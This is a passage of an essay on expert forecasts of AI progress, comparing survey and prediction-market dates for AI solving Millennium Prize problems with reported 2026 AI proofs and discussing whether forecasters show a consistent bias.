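The most extreme late forecast is for mathematics. According to Todd, the median forecast in the December 2024 ESPAI round was that AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. The previous round's forecast was 27 years away, or about 2050, so the date seems to have moved slightly later while the date for HLMI moved five years earlier.

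An internal OpenAI model solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems in September 2026. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents the model's proof that solutions to the equations for fluid motion can develop a singularity, a breakdown of smooth flow, in finite time. The proof came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets computers check proofs. In October, OpenAI released 706 significant results at once, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

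Then on 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Two independent groups confirmed the 17-million-line Lean proof the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026). Alpöge guided some of the work, so Navier–Stokes better matches ESPAI's requirement that the AI solve the problem without further human input.

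Other forecasters were closer than the ESPAI respondents but still late. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027. The crowd forecast in Metaculus's *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) had a median of December 2035, but only 17 people had contributed, and the question also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal.

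Forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis remained far off even after the Navier–Stokes problem was solved. Superforecasters then gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, suggested "maybe 2050" for the Riemann hypothesis 35 days before the proof. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the Metaculus forecast was still about 2035 just before the announcement, though many users don't keep their forecasts up to date.

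When an event given a 10% chance happens, that does not by itself show that forecasters are biased, and these mathematical results are not independent, because a few related models produced most of them. An error of 28 years is harder to excuse, but part of it may come from a mistaken belief about what AI is good at rather than from misjudging the pace of progress. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Someone who believed in that gap could have extrapolated the FrontierMath scores perfectly and still predicted that Navier–Stokes was decades away.

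### Whether one bias can fit both kinds of error

A general tendency to underrate progress doesn't explain the forecasts that were too early. *AI 2027* predicted progress that was too fast on a software benchmark and too slow on revenue, though the same people made both forecasts at the same time. The 2016 ESPAI respondents expected AI to fold laundry and beat the best human Angry Birds players by about 2022, but graders found in early 2023 that neither had happened. In August 2026, when AI was solving dozens of open problems in mathematics, Cotra called her forecast about planning a wedding for 100 guests "very clearly far from falsified".

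A single bias could still explain the forecasts if experts expect AI to improve at roughly the same rate on every task. They would then predict progress that is too slow on tasks with answers a computer can check, where developers can train models cheaply, and too fast on robots and errands. This fits most of the cases better than optimism or pessimism does. But it would really be a mistake about which tasks are easy. It also explains poker poorly, because a game with clear rules and a score is the kind of task AI should master early, and the 2016 respondents correctly expected that it would.

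Forecasters can also swing from underestimating progress to overestimating it when news arrives, which people with a fixed bias towards expecting slow progress wouldn't do. After the Riemann proof, the chance prediction markets gave of someone resolving P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. thezvi considers that an overreaction. AI Digest's respondents had similarly overshot on FrontierMath after the o3 announcement.

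The best argument for a lasting bias is that forecasts keep moving the same way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* finds that dates for AGI have moved earlier in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. A forecaster who expects to move her date earlier next year should move it now, so her revisions should not have a predictable direction:

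$$E[p_{\text{next year}} \mid \text{what she knows now}] = p_{\text{now}}$$

In December 2024, Eliezer Yudkowsky told his readers to imagine how they would feel on hearing that AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and to feel that way already, since the news would come sooner or later.

However, a run of revisions in one direction doesn't show that the forecasters broke this rule. If AI progress surprised well-informed people several times in a row, their dates should have moved earlier each time. The three methods' forecasts also changed in response to the same events, so they aren't three separate confirmations. Among people who answered the same question twice, the change was modest. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in 2025 and again in 2026 to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, the average expert's rating rose by 0.20 points and the average superforecaster's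 by 0.39.

### A late forecast and a mistake about the past

An expert who knows every published result can still forecast too late a date, and the panelists who gave time horizon forecasts may have done so. But an expert who forecast 2027 for the poker milestone must have been unaware of a result or rejected it.

Exponential growth bias can connect the two errors when people estimate the present from an old observation, as the coronavirus participants did and as the researcher who last checked in 2019 would. This is most likely for abilities that improve gradually, such as writing code. A researcher who knew that models could complete single lines in 2019 might well have guessed that they still couldn't write whole functions in 2022, and so have predicted that they would manage quicksort a few years later. Poker is different because a single match mostly settled whether AI had reached the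 milestone, so a researcher's idea of growth rates mattered much less than whether she had heard of the match.
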